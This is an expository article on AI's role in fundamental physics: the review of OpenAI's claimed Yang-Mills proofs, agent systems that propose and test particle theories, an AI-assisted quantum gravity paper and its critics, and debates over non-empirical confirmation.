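On 26 October, OpenAI claimed existence proofs for pure Yang–Mills theory, which contains only gluons, for quantum chromodynamics, which adds quarks, and for a unified theory that could replace the Standard Model at very short distances. The *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*, from the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics (KITP) in California, calls the pure Yang–Mills proof a subproblem of this larger result.

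OpenAI gave the proofs to David Gross of the Kavli Institute instead of publishing them. Gross, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering that the strong force weakens at short distances, assembled a committee with Douglas, Nekrasov, Arthur Jaffe and Igor Klebanov. Jaffe is a leading figure in the rigorous construction of quantum field theories, and Douglas had followed work on this problem for twenty years.

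The committee began with the Lean proof for pure Yang–Mills theory. On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and comparing the formal proof with the prose version. Later that month they released the Lean code with a validation and an assessment.

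They found that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to establish that the theory its models had built was Yang–Mills theory. In a fourth statement, on 25 November, the committee explained that a computer settles whether a formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

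A theorem could fall short in this way if it stated only that some quantum theory in four dimensions satisfies the standard axioms. Lean and any mathematician would accept a proof of this, but a free field already satisfies the axioms. A theorem about Yang–Mills theory also has to connect the constructed theory to the Yang–Mills equations, and a physicist has to judge which connections are enough. OpenAI's construction was better than the theorem about it, so the committee had to strengthen the statement rather than reject the result.

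The committee also found that OpenAI's material did not properly credit the earlier work on which the construction rests. A proof checker can't detect this, because missing citations don't make a proof invalid. Credit was already a sensitive issue. *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026), a post on Matt von Hippel's blog 4 gravitons, reports that Ethan Sussman and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge had been working on the same problem with AI. They posted unfinished work online, but OpenAI's timeline puts its own result earlier.

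Physicists also struggled to understand the argument. Antipov (2026), in *Нейросеть OpenAI поставила физиков в тупик*, reported on 12 November that nobody could fully make sense of it. With Lean, people can accept a proof they don't understand, as long as they understand the theorem. This is very useful for a long proof, but it leaves them with little idea of why the result holds or how to adapt it.

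### What the review cost

Checking a formal proof can take a lot of computing. Anthropic's formalisation of a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 13 million lines of code. The Xena post reports that its author ran out of memory trying to check it, and Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. But the check needed no judgment, and anyone with a similar machine can repeat it.

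The committee's work took much more expert time. Five senior physicists needed between two and four weeks to establish what one formal theorem meant, and they were among the few people qualified to do it. By 25 November they had reported only on the first submission. They were still assessing the rest and planned to recruit more experts.

Some of this difficulty comes from going first. Once researchers agree on a formal definition of Yang–Mills theory, later proofs can use it, and reviewers can concentrate on what is new. Krippendorf and colleagues make this case for shared libraries such as Physlib, whose definitions other people have reviewed. They also observe that AI is weaker at choosing definitions and designing libraries than at writing proofs. If that continues, AI will produce formal proofs faster than physicists can work out what the definitions in them describe.

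### The dispute over release

The committee kept OpenAI's material private during the review, which annoyed many people. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence wanted it released immediately, so that everyone had a fair chance to understand and use the result. Woit complained on the blog Not Even Wrong that the committee was keeping the proofs secret "for their own use".

Von Hippel saw some reason to wait, because OpenAI's earlier AI-written papers had been badly written and only physicists could judge whether the proof was really about Yang–Mills theory. But he found it hard to argue against openness, and suggested releasing the Lean code while holding back the paper.

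In its fourth statement, the committee defended the delay. It argued that the weak theorem and the missing credit were good reasons to hold such material for a short, fixed period and then release it with an account of what it does and doesn't establish. The preprint server arXiv already holds papers for a few days while moderators look at them. But the committee conceded that a group should not set such a policy for itself and called for an open discussion, preferably organised by a professional society.

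Until that discussion happens, the committee will not delay anything. On 25 November it released all the remaining OpenAI material it held, marking each item as unassessed and listing the problems already known. The release was not an endorsement, so the claims about quantum chromodynamics and the Standard Model deserve less confidence for now than the pure Yang–Mills result.

### What the proof is good for

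Woit called the announcement a publicity stunt and contrasted OpenAI's much larger claims with the proof that the committee first released. Other physicists were indifferent because the proof doesn't change any predictions and they already trusted the theory.

Von Hippel thinks physicists' indifference to rigorous proof is partly out of date. Rigorous mathematics used to be so slow that physicists had usually moved on by the time a proof arrived. AI has made it fast, and once part of physics can be written in Lean, a model can train on it with automatic feedback. He therefore expects AI to improve quickly at any area of physics that has workable axioms.

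Machine-checked proof could matter most in disputes about what a theory implies. Von Hippel gives examples from quantum gravity, the attempt to combine quantum mechanics with gravity. String theorists believe that the different versions of their theory are all forms of one theory, and others doubt it. Researchers in loop quantum gravity think their theory can produce a world like ours, while critics think it crumples space and time. If these theories had axioms, a proof might settle such disputes, though finding out which theory describes nature would still take experiments.

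But physicists often disagree about the axioms. A few weeks earlier, von Hippel had written that solving quantum gravity is a matter of "which bullets you're willing to bite", not of technical skill. A proof from axioms that only one side accepts would not end an argument, but it could still be useful to know exactly which assumption the two sides disagree on.

Von Hippel also doubts that AI companies will take on these questions unless the work is cheap or brings good publicity. The mass gap is the obvious next target because proving it would complete the prize problem, and the theory now has a precise definition to start from. He writes that if AI can't prove the mass gap, it probably can't do much else with Yang–Mills theory.

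## New theories and the experiments that test them

A proof can establish that a theory exists and what follows from it, but a different theory may describe nature. In *The FERMIACC*, Agrawal, Craig and colleagues (2026) argue that particle physics has "altogether too many" theories that agree with all the data, and that for most of its open problems no amount of computing will identify the right one. Philosophers call this the underdetermination of theory by evidence.

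### Why so many theories fit

Much of the problem comes from decoupling, which means that heavy particles have little effect on experiments at much lower energies. A particle too heavy for an experiment to produce typically changes the results by a fraction of about (E/M)², where E is the energy of the experiment and M is the energy needed to make the particle. In an experiment at 0.1 TeV, a particle of 100 TeV changes the results by about one part in a million. (A TeV is roughly a thousand times the energy in a proton's mass.) Measurements accurate to one part in a thousand can't detect the effects of particles heavier than about 3 TeV. Theorists can add any number of such particles, with any charges that pass the anomaly tests, and the theory will agree with the data as well as before.

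String theory has the same problem in another form. It needs more dimensions than the four we observe, and the extra ones must curl up too small to see. Each stable way of curling them up is called a vacuum, and each has its own particles and forces at low energy. A common estimate is about 10⁵⁰⁰ vacua. If they were spread evenly over the possible values of the Standard Model's nineteen or so constants, and physicists had measured every constant to ten digits, only one vacuum in 10¹⁹⁰ would match, which would still leave 10³¹⁰. The real distribution is unknown, and some physicists doubt that all these vacua exist. Fleming and colleagues list searching through them among the tasks that AI agents can already automate or soon will. A search might find a vacuum that matches our world, but it would probably find many.

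### The 750 GeV excess

In December 2015 the two largest experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, ATLAS and CMS, reported slightly more pairs of photons than expected with a combined energy near 750 GeV. A new particle that decays into two photons would produce such an excess. Physicists measure how surprising an excess is in standard deviations, written σ. The ATLAS excess was 3.6σ and the CMS excess was 2.6σ. At a given energy, chance alone would produce an excess at least as large as the ATLAS one about once in 6,300 tries, and one at least as large as the CMS one about once in 215.

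According to Agrawal and colleagues, theorists wrote more than 500 papers to explain the excess. They proposed many kinds of particle, and a large number of the proposals were consistent and agreed with everything known at the time. In August 2016 the experiments reported on about four times as much new data, and the excess had disappeared because it was a chance fluctuation. No internal check could have exposed the mistake, because the theories' only fault was that they explained an effect that wasn't real.

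### Waiting for the experiment

Physicists settled the 750 GeV question in eight months because the collider was already running. Finding the Higgs boson took 48 years from 1964, when several theorists proposed the mechanism behind it. The theory didn't predict the particle's mass, so experimenters had to search a wide range of energies. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, approved the LHC in 1994 and announced the discovery in July 2012. The machine cost roughly 5 billion Swiss francs, even though CERN reused an existing tunnel.

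The Higgs boson turned out to be real. SU(5) unification, which Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow proposed in 1974, was at least as attractive and in its simplest form was wrong. It combines the three forces of the Standard Model into one. The fifteen left-handed particles of a generation fit exactly into a group of five and a group of ten, whose anomalies are −1 and +1 and so cancel. The group of five contains three down antiquarks, an electron and a neutrino, and the theory requires their electric charges to add up to zero. If each antiquark has charge q, then

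3q − 1 + 0 = 0

so q is 1/3, as observed.

Because quarks and electrons belong to the same group, the theory also contains new, very heavy particles that turn one into the other. These would make protons decay, most often into a positron and a pion. The Standard Model predicts no measurable proton decay, so even a few clear cases would be evidence of something new. An experiment can therefore detect the effects of particles about a trillion times too heavy for any collider, despite decoupling.

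Nobody can watch one proton for 10³⁴ years, but a detector can watch 10³⁴ protons for one year. A water molecule has ten protons, and 18 grams of water contain 6 × 10²³ molecules, so a tonne contains about 3.3 × 10²⁹ protons. If the average lifetime is 10³⁴ years, then seeing one decay a year takes

10³⁴ / (3.3 × 10²⁹) ≈ 30,000 tonnes

of water, deep underground to keep out cosmic rays, with light sensors all around it.

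The simplest SU(5) theory predicted a proton lifetime of no more than about 10³¹ years. In the early 1980s physicists filled a tank in an Ohio salt mine with several thousand tonnes of water. With a lifetime of 10³¹ years, about 110 protons a year should have decayed in the 3,300 tonnes they searched. They found no decays that they could distinguish from background, and by the middle of the decade physicists had ruled out the theory.

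Super-Kamiokande in Japan has since gone much further. Its 2020 result used the equivalent of 450,000 tonnes of water watched for a year, or 1.5 × 10³⁵ protons. It would recognise about 40 percent of the decays. If the true average were 2.3 recognised decays, the chance of seeing none would be e^(−2.3), or 10 percent, so seeing none excludes shorter lifetimes than

0.4 × 1.5 × 10³⁵ / 2.3 ≈ 2.6 × 10³⁴ years

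with 90 percent confidence. The published limit is 2.4 × 10³⁴.

Even this does not rule out unification in general, because theorists have many versions with heavier new particles, which predict longer proton lifetimes. The predicted lifetime grows as the fourth power of the particles' mass, so making them ten times heavier makes the proton live ten thousand times longer. At a lifetime of 10³⁶ years, seeing one decay a year would take three million tonnes of water.

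Quantum gravity is further out of reach. Its effects should become strong near the Planck energy, about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ TeV. The LHC collides protons at 13.6 TeV, about 10¹⁵ times too low. With the same magnets, a circular collider's energy grows in proportion to its radius, so reaching the Planck energy would take a ring about 450 light-years in radius. At the LHC, the effects of quantum gravity would be around one part in 10³⁰ by the (E/M)² rule. Andreas Karch, a physicist at the University of Texas at Austin, says in Huxiu's *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026) that the field has plenty of ideas and the trouble is with experiments. The article draws on interviews from Kagan-Kans's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026).

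### Testing a theory on old data

Physicists can often test a new theory against existing data, as Einstein did with general relativity and Mercury's orbit. This is much faster than building a new experiment, and it can rule out many theories.

Physicists at collider experiments publish how many collisions of a certain kind they expected from known physics and how many they saw. Suppose they expected 3 and saw 3. If a new theory predicts 10 more, for a total of 13, the chance of seeing 3 or fewer is about one in a thousand, so the result excludes the theory. If it predicts only 2 more, for a total of 5, the chance is about one in four, so the result doesn't exclude it. The hard part is working out how many collisions the theory adds. To do this, physicists have to simulate the new particles, their debris and the detector, then apply the experimenters' selection rules. They call this recasting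 a search.

Cosmology also constrains new theories. The Planck satellite's measurements of light from the early universe imply that the universe then contained 2.99 ± 0.17 kinds of neutrino or similar low-mass particle. A theory that adds one more, equally abundant kind predicts about 4, which is six error bars away. Precision experiments can also test for particles too heavy for the LHC to make. Measurements of how evenly an electron's charge is distributed, for instance, exclude many theories that predict such particles.

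A single observation can eliminate a whole family of theories. In August 2017, gravitational waves and gamma rays from two merging neutron stars reached Earth 1.7 seconds apart after travelling for about 130 million years. Their speeds therefore agree to about one part in 10¹⁵. This ruled out many theories of modified gravity that physicists had designed to explain why the expansion of the universe is speeding up, because those theories predicted different speeds. Anyone proposing a new theory of this kind can now calculate the speed it predicts for gravitational waves and know the same day whether the 2017 measurement rules it out.

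### What the agents do

The FERMIACC is a set of agents, built on OpenAI's models, that proposes new particles to explain an excess in collider data. One agent reads the experimenters' paper and writes a proposal. Another criticises it on six counts, including whether it is physically consistent, whether it differs from earlier proposals and whether it justifies every mass and interaction strength. A third revises the proposal. Standard physics software then checks that the equations respect the required symmetries, simulates the collisions and the detector, and counts how many simulated collisions would pass the experiment's selection. The detector simulation is a fast approximation, so it is less accurate than the thorough analysis whose computing needs Grosso and colleagues estimated, but it needs much less computing.

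Agrawal and colleagues tried the system on the 750 GeV excess, and its proposals covered most types of theory that physicists published in 2015 and 2016. They point out that the AI models had those papers in their training data. A better test was a pair of 3.9σ excesses that CMS had found in collisions producing four jets (sprays of particles). Physicists had published only three explanations besides CMS's own, and the agents produced different ones.

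The simulations also exposed a recurring mistake. For both four-jet excesses, the agents made the new particle's interaction with gluons very weak so that it would not decay back into gluons instead of into the intended particles. But the collider would have to produce the particle from gluons, so the theory predicted too few events. One of the 750 GeV proposals had the same fault. Agrawal and colleagues had run each proposal only once, and they expect that feeding the results back to the agents would help.

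The examples do not compare the proposed theories with related searches that found nothing, although those searches are more likely to expose a wrong theory than the excess it was designed to explain. To explain a 2.8σ excess in another ATLAS search, the agents proposed a 1.3 TeV particle that interacts through the strong force. The LHC should also make such particles in pairs, and Agrawal and colleagues say that searches for pairs would presumably constrain the proposal. The agents did not check, because Agrawal and colleagues left tests against related searches for future versions, along with checking the simulation by reproducing a published result. For now, the system compares a theory mainly with the excess that prompted it. A theory can still fail that comparison, as the gluon mistake shows.

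Other groups are working on the missing parts. *Agentic Re-Casting using Agentic Re-Simulations* (2026) presents agents that repeat the simulations behind LHC searches and help fit a theory to many results at once. *Collider-Bench* (2026) tests how well agents reproduce published analyses. Fleming and colleagues think current or near-term AI can automate setting limits on whole families of theories. If it can, checking a new particle physics theory against the archive could become routine, at least where the experimenters published enough detail.

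### Many theories and one dataset

The 3.6σ at ATLAS was a local significance, based on the chance of so large an excess at that particular energy. But ATLAS had searched from 200 to 2,000 GeV and would have reported an excess anywhere in that range. Allowing for this reduced the significance to about 2σ, or one chance in 44, as if ATLAS had made about 140 separate tries. The LHC experiments have published hundreds of searches, so some are bound to contain one-in-44 flukes.

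Theorists wrote the 500 papers after the 750 GeV fluke appeared, so the papers did not make it any more likely. But an AI system that starts with many theories and looks for support for each in the same data does create false discoveries. The chance of at least one false discovery rises with the number of wrong theories tested, just as the chance of solving a problem rises with the number of attempts. At 3σ, a wrong theory has about one chance in 740 of appearing to be supported, so if a thousand wrong theories are tested independently, the chance that at least one appears to be supported is 74 percent.

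*CosmoAgent* (2026) had eight language models each evaluate a thousand initial proposals for modified-gravity theories that might explain the recent expansion of the universe. If 8,000 wrong theories each faced an independent test at 3σ, about eleven would pass. Many of the proposed theories predict nearly the same expansion, which lowers the effective number of independent tests, but measuring by how much requires a separate study.

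To guard against false alarms, particle physicists usually require a discovery to reach 5σ, which means that chance alone would produce a signal at least that strong about once in 3.5 million tries. Even 8,000 independent tries would then give a false alarm only about 0.2 percent of the time. Physicists also correct for the number of tries, which requires counting all of them. People seldom record the ideas they drop after a glance at the data, but the FERMIACC logs every proposal, criticism and repair. In this respect, agents could be easier to audit than theorists.

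Experimenters also use blinding, which means they settle their method of analysis before looking at the part of the data where a signal might be. Theorists can hold out data for a similar purpose, but a language model may already have read the published results. Data taken after the model was trained are safer. New data also led to the disappearance of the 750 GeV excess in 2016.

None of these defences helps if the measurement itself is wrong. In 2011 the OPERA collaboration reported neutrinos travelling faster than light, with a significance of 6σ. The error came mainly from a loose fibre-optic cable.

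### A quantum theory of gravity written with AI

*An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (Chandrasekaran, 2026), which appeared on 25 November 2026, claims to give a quantum theory of gravity in four dimensions. There was no suitable archive of data to test it. Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford who also works at OpenAI, developed several of the calculations and proofs with GPT-6 Astra over many months, using about 400 million tokens.

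The usual approach to quantum gravity treats gravity as small ripples on a fixed spacetime, and its calculations produce infinities that physicists can remove only by adding infinitely many new constants. Chandrasekaran starts with a causal diamond, the region of spacetime that one event can influence and that can influence a given later event. Light rays form its boundary. He solves Einstein's constraints on that boundary, applies quantum theory to the quantities that remain free, and joins diamonds together to describe larger regions. He argues that the infinities disappear, that a diamond of limited size has only finitely many independent quantum states, and that Einstein's equations emerge at low energy.

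The proposal passes one numerical check. A black hole's entropy is its area divided by four, in Planck units, plus a small correction. If we call the first term s, Chandrasekaran's correction for a black hole of fixed mass is (106/45) log s, which matches an earlier calculation by Ashoke Sen. For a black hole as heavy as the Sun, s is about 10⁷⁷ and the correction is about 420, so no measurement could detect it. The match is also limited evidence for the proposal, because Sen's method uses only the low-energy behaviour of gravity. Any theory that reduces to general relativity, with no other massless particles, should give the same number.

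Other physicists found problems within days. Mogni's *Comment on "An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone"* (29 November 2026) focuses on the claim that a diamond has finitely many states. Chandrasekaran limits the diamond's size with a "clock" that measures how far light travels along the boundary from near the diamond's earliest point to its widest part. Gravitational waves delay the light, so limiting the clock's reading should restrict the waves as well as the size.

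Mogni objects that the uncertainty principle prevents the waves from being completely still. In a simplified version of the theory, dividing the light's path into finer and finer steps eventually raises the smallest possible clock reading above any limit, which leaves the diamond with no states. Subtracting the unavoidable part of the delay fixes this, but in a similar approximation it can allow infinitely many states. Mogni says it is still open whether the full theory fails in the same way.

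A second objection applies even if the clock works. Chandrasekaran's proof that the number of states, d, is finite uses a sum in which each state contributes at least c and at most 1, where c is a fixed positive number. The sum lies between cd and d, so it is finite only if d is. Assuming that the sum is finite therefore assumes the conclusion, and Mogni finds no independent argument in the paper that the sum is finite.

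Three days earlier, *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* (Oppenheim, 2026) had made the same complaint and concluded that the paper "doesn't even come close" to establishing a theory. Oppenheim asked a group of Claude agents to list the known obstacles to this kind of approach and check how the paper dealt with them. They listed 21 and judged that the paper solves one minor obstacle, sidesteps seven, assumes away six and does not mention the other seven. Oppenheim, who works on a rival theory, had not checked every detail of their work. *Quantum Gravity Solved?* (2026), a post on the physics blog atdotde, also used Claude to go through the paper and raised several important concerns.

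Oppenheim suggests three quick checks for the many similar papers likely to follow. A theory should give the right black hole entropy by counting states, keep general relativity's freedom to use any coordinates, and reduce to general relativity in the classical limit. These conditions are necessary and can be checked without an experiment, which could save readers a lot of time, but more than one theory might meet them.

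Chandrasekaran himself raises the possibility that two quantum versions of gravity could both be free of infinities and have the same classical limit, yet predict different probabilities for the same measurement. He would like to know whether general principles exclude this. As an "important test", he proposes calculating how often two gravitons scatter off each other at right angles. The calculation would show whether his method gives sensible answers, but there is no prospect of comparing them with an experiment, because the probability at LHC energies would be on the order of 10⁻⁶⁰.

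### Could an experiment decide?

Some approaches to quantum gravity could be tested through cosmology. They predict that dark energy, which drives the accelerating expansion of the universe, changes with time, and recent galaxy surveys have given hints that it does. *Constraining quantum-gravity predictions for evolving dark energy* (2026) aims to narrow these predictions. But evidence of a change would not establish that quantum gravity was the cause, because *CosmoAgent*'s searches found several other candidates, including a hypothetical field similar to the axion.

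A laboratory experiment might show whether gravity is quantum. In 2017 Sougato Bose and colleagues, and separately Chiara Marletto and Vlatko Vedral, proposed putting two tiny objects side by side, each in a quantum superposition of two places. If gravity is quantum, the pull between the objects should entangle them, so that neither has a definite quantum state of its own. A classical gravitational field could not entangle them, under assumptions that physicists still debate.

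The size of the effect depends on the phase

Gm²t / ħd

where m is the mass of each object, d is the distance between them, t is how long the superposition lasts, and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. For a mass of 10⁻¹⁴ kilograms, a distance of 0.2 millimetres and a time of 2.5 seconds, this is about 0.8 radians, which is large enough to measure. The difficulty is in preparing the objects. By early 2026 the heaviest that physicists had put into a comparable superposition were clusters of several thousand sodium atoms, which are about thirty million times too light. In the other direction, a group in Vienna measured the gravity of a 90-milligram gold sphere in 2021, a record at the time, but that is about ten billion times too heavy. The experiment is probably still many years away.

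Entanglement would be strong evidence against theories in which gravity stays classical, including Oppenheim's. It would not help physicists choose between string theory, loop quantum gravity and a repaired version of Chandrasekaran's proposal, because any quantum theory of gravity that reproduces Newton's law in the usual way should predict the same phase at such low energies.

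## Confirmation without experiment

Experiments are unlikely to distinguish between theories of quantum gravity soon, but many physicists already believe one of them. In *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation*, Carlo Rovelli (2016) cites the string theorist Joe Polchinski, who put the probability that string theory is correct at 98.5 percent.

The philosopher Richard Dawid (2017), in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, argues that physicists can have good reasons to trust a theory before anyone tests it. He relies on three arguments:

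- The no-alternatives argument: physicists have searched hard for another theory that solves the same problem and have not found one.
- The unexpected-explanation argument: the theory turns out to explain things that its inventors were not trying to explain.
- The track-record argument, which Dawid calls meta-inductive: earlier theories in the field with similar support usually passed their tests once experimenters could run them.

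A theory doesn't predict these facts about itself, but Dawid argues that they bear on whether it is right because they indicate how many other theories are possible. If only one theory could solve a set of problems, a search for others would fail, the theory would solve problems it was not designed for, and earlier theories in the same position would have turned out right. Physicists are more likely to have found the right theory when there are fewer possible ones.

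Dawid calls a theory "right" if it agrees with all the data that experiments could collect within some range, such as up to a certain energy. Like statisticians, he says evidence "confirms" a theory if it raises the theory's probability, even slightly. He says nobody has ever established a theory conclusively in this way, and he doesn't expect anyone to.

### The no-alternatives argument in numbers

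Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, turned the first argument into a theorem. They proved, under several assumptions, that a failed search for alternatives to a known theory raises the probability that the theory is right. They count as alternatives only theories that meet the same theoretical requirements, fit the existing data and make different predictions for future experiments. The proof assumes that extra alternatives never make a search more likely to fail or the known theory more likely to be right, and that the difficulty of the problem is independent of the number of alternatives. It also assumes that the search result is evidence about the theory only through what it shows about that number, and that the person judging is not already certain how many alternatives there are.

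A small example shows how much the result depends on prior beliefs. Suppose there are either no alternatives, in which case the known theory is right, or nine, in which case it has one chance in ten. With no alternatives, a search must fail. With nine, suppose it fails 20 percent of the time. If p is the prior probability that there are no alternatives, then after a failed search that probability becomes

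p / (p + 0.2(1 − p))

| Prior probability of no alternatives | Belief in the theory before the search | Belief after the search fails |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 85% |
| 10% | 19% | 42% |
| 1% | 11% | 14% |

The theorem holds in every row, but the sceptic's confidence in the last row rises by only three points. Menon (2018), in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, therefore objects that the theorem can't guarantee more than negligible confirmation. Dawid replies that the priors needed for a larger effect are plausible in a field that has been successful.

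Scientists may also fail to find alternatives because the problem is too hard for them. Suppose the 20 percent chance of missing all nine alternatives is an average over two cases. There is a one-in-five chance that the problem is hard, and a search would then miss them all 80 percent of the time. Otherwise the problem is easy, and a search would miss them all 5 percent of the time. In the middle row, the failed search then raises the probability that the problem is hard from 20 to 59 percent, a larger increase than the theory gets. Dawid and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen.

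The track-record argument helps with both difficulties, because physicists' incompetence can't explain why their earlier theories succeeded. Suppose two earlier theories passed their tests, and each had as many alternatives as the new one. Two successes are certain if there are no alternatives, but have only a 1 in 100 chance if there are nine. The successes therefore raise the sceptic's probability that there are no alternatives from 1 percent to 50 percent, and a failed search for alternatives then raises belief in the new theory to 85 percent.

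The argument in this example rests mostly on the track record of earlier theories, so it depends heavily on which theories are included. Dawid's best case is the Higgs mechanism, which particle physicists trusted almost unanimously before experimenters found the particle in 2012. General relativity is a less convincing precedent. *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics* (2021) points out that Einstein was checking his theory against Mercury's orbit while he developed it, and that rival theories were in circulation. Dawid also admits that string theory is so much harder than its predecessors that physicists may be worse at judging which other theories are possible. He relies on the theory's unexpected explanations to show that they understand the subject well enough to judge.

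### Is this still science?

In *Defend the integrity of physics* (2014), George Ellis and Joe Silk accused Dawid and others of "moving the goalposts" by letting theoretical discoveries take the place of observations. They argued that physicists can't know that a theory has no alternatives, and that there may be no unified theory to find if gravity is different in kind from the other forces. They would ask the supporters of any theory what evidence would persuade them to abandon it, and if there were none, they would not call the theory scientific.

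Dawid replies that a theory can become more probable without being established, and that only strong experimental tests can establish it. He also limits his arguments to theories that should make testable predictions once physicists understand them well enough. This answers the charge that he wants to abolish testing, but the premise remains in doubt because a failed search covers only theories that meet the requirements the searchers chose.

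Rovelli makes the same point using his own field, loop quantum gravity. String theorists call their theory "the only game in town", and so do supporters of loop quantum gravity, who start from different assumptions. Dawid's model can describe this, because each group counts alternatives under its own requirements, but it can't determine which requirements nature meets.

Rovelli also objects to the word "confirmation", because most scientists take it to mean evidence strong enough to rely on. Dardashti and Hartmann, in *Assessing Scientific Theories*, reply that he confuses confirmation with acceptance. Evidence that raises a theory's probability from 1 to 5 percent confirms it, but nobody should accept a theory at 5 percent. The distinction is sound, but a physicist who hears that string theory has been confirmed will probably still think the evidence is strong enough to rely on.

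Other critics worry that the arguments could support almost anything. Dawid (2020), in *Meta-Empirical Confirmation*, maintains that they discriminate well enough to be useful. They don't support every theory. De Baerdemaeker and Dawid find that they don't support MOND, a 1983 proposal to change the law of motion or gravity instead of adding dark matter, partly because dark matter is a known alternative. Wolf (2023), in *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment*, finds that they don't make a compelling case for inflation, the idea that the early universe briefly expanded at an enormous rate.

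Dawid largely agrees with his critics about beauty. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder argues in the book *Lost in Math* that a taste for beautiful theories has led physicists astray. Dawid also rejects beauty as evidence, because physicists have no agreed way to measure it and no observation connecting it with success. Ellis and Silk point out that the steady-state theory of the universe and the simplest SU(5) theory were beautiful but wrong.

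### String theory after 1984

In 1984 few people worked on string theory, and many physicists expected anomalies to rule out the versions that contained forces like those of the Standard Model. Michael Green and John Schwarz then showed that the anomalies cancel in ten dimensions for a particular choice of gauge group. One of the conditions is that the theory must have exactly 496 force-carrying particles. The group SO(32) has

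32 × 31 / 2 = 496

and it passes the other conditions as well. Hundreds of physicists soon took up the subject.

Another group, E₈ × E₈, has 2 × 248 = 496 force carriers and also passes, but no known string theory used it. Within months, David Gross and three colleagues had constructed one that did. A consistency condition on ordinary particles had unexpectedly pointed to a new string theory.

The result also supports a limited no-alternatives argument. Only two other groups satisfy the anomaly conditions, and in 2010 Allan Adams, Oliver DeWolfe and Washington Taylor showed that both are inconsistent for another reason. So in ten dimensions, any theory that combines gravity, gauge forces and the minimum amount of supersymmetry must use one of the two groups that string theory provides. This proof is stronger support than a failed search, which could have missed an alternative.

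But it applies only to supersymmetric theories in ten dimensions, and no experiment has shown that nature is either supersymmetric or ten-dimensional. More than forty years later, string theory has not had an experimental test of its own. Dawid and colleagues also count theories as the same if they differ only in details such as the value of a parameter. By that rule, string theory's enormous number of vacua might count as a single theory. The argument could then support string theory in general while giving almost no guidance about what a collider would detect.

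### Hawking radiation

In 1974 Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes give off heat. For a black hole as heavy as the Sun, the temperature is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ degrees above absolute zero. The radiation left over from the early universe is more than 40 million times hotter, so it swamps the effect. Most physicists believe that black holes emit Hawking radiation, even though astronomers have never observed it from one.

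Physicists have better reasons to believe Hawking's result that black holes have a temperature than to believe string theory. Hawking derived it from quantum field theory and general relativity, which have both passed many tests elsewhere, rather than from a new theory. He had at first rejected Jacob Bekenstein's proposal that black holes have entropy, but his own calculation unexpectedly gave the temperature that the proposal needed.

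The calculation's weak point is that it traces the radiation back to waves near the black hole's edge whose frequencies are so high that neither theory may apply. Physicists have looked for evidence in analogues, laboratory systems that obey similar equations. In 2016 Jeff Steinhauer reported Hawking radiation of sound in a cloud of ultracold atoms and called it experimental confirmation of Hawking's prediction. The theorist Daniel Harlow called the experiment "an amusing feat of engineering" that would teach physicists nothing about black holes.

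Dardashti and Hartmann show that the disagreement depends on one assumption, that the radiation isn't affected by what happens at the highest frequencies. If this could be true of atoms and black holes for the same reason, seeing the effect in atoms makes it more likely in black holes. Someone who is sure that atoms and spacetime have nothing relevant in common has no reason to change their mind. Either way, physicists can't yet count Hawking radiation as a success, because nobody has tested it on a black hole.

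### Supersymmetry at the LHC

Physicists could test supersymmetry, and many expected the Large Hadron Collider to find the partner particles the theory predicts. One reason was the mass of the Higgs boson. In the Standard Model, quantum corrections to this mass may be at least ten trillion times larger than the mass itself, so another term has to cancel them almost exactly. Physicists call such a close cancellation unnatural. In a supersymmetric theory, the contributions of particles and their partners mostly cancel each other, but only if the partners are not too heavy.

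This led to fairly definite expectations. A 1987 paper by Barbieri and Giudice, quoted on Hossenfelder's blog Backreaction, derived an upper limit on the partners' masses "in the TeV range". The LHC has searched that range for most kinds of partner and found none.

Hossenfelder (2018), in *Screams for Explanation*, argues that the reasoning behind naturalness was faulty from the start. To call a cancellation unlikely, physicists need to know how probable the different values of a constant are, and they can't learn this from observing only one universe. To Hossenfelder's knowledge, naturalness has also produced only one successful prediction, the charm quark, and at least three failures, including the Higgs mass.

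Dawid can reply that naturalness was never one of his three arguments. In *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry* (2024), Dawid and James Wells conclude that naturalness was far from the strongest reason to expect supersymmetry, which could also explain dark matter and follows from string theory. They calculate that the LHC results should only moderately lower an optimist's belief in supersymmetry. Rovelli thinks the same results should dramatically lower belief in string theory.

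The size of the drop depends on how likely the LHC was to find the particles if they exist. For someone who was 70 percent confident beforehand, confidence should fall to 32 percent if the LHC had an 80 percent chance of finding them, but only to 62 percent if it had a 30 percent chance. Supporters can choose the 30 percent figure by allowing heavier partners. A set of slides, *A Probabilistic Assessment of the Status of Supersymmetry*, counts supersymmetry as low-energy if no partner is above 10 TeV, which is well beyond what the LHC has searched. That definition may be reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test than the expectations of 1987 did.

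The track record has a similar problem. If physicists wait until the results are in to decide which theories had the right kind of support, they can count the Higgs boson as a success and leave out supersymmetry. To avoid this, they would have to list the theories before seeing the results, as in a blinded analysis.

### If machines can search

Dawid and colleagues count computing resources in how hard a problem is, so in their model a machine search that needs little computing makes alternatives easier to find. Suppose the search had a 2 percent chance of missing all nine alternatives, instead of 20 percent. If it found nothing, in the middle row of the table belief would rise from 19 to 86 percent instead of to 42, and the sceptic's belief would rise from 11 to 40 percent. If it found even one genuine alternative, belief would fall to 10 percent in every row.

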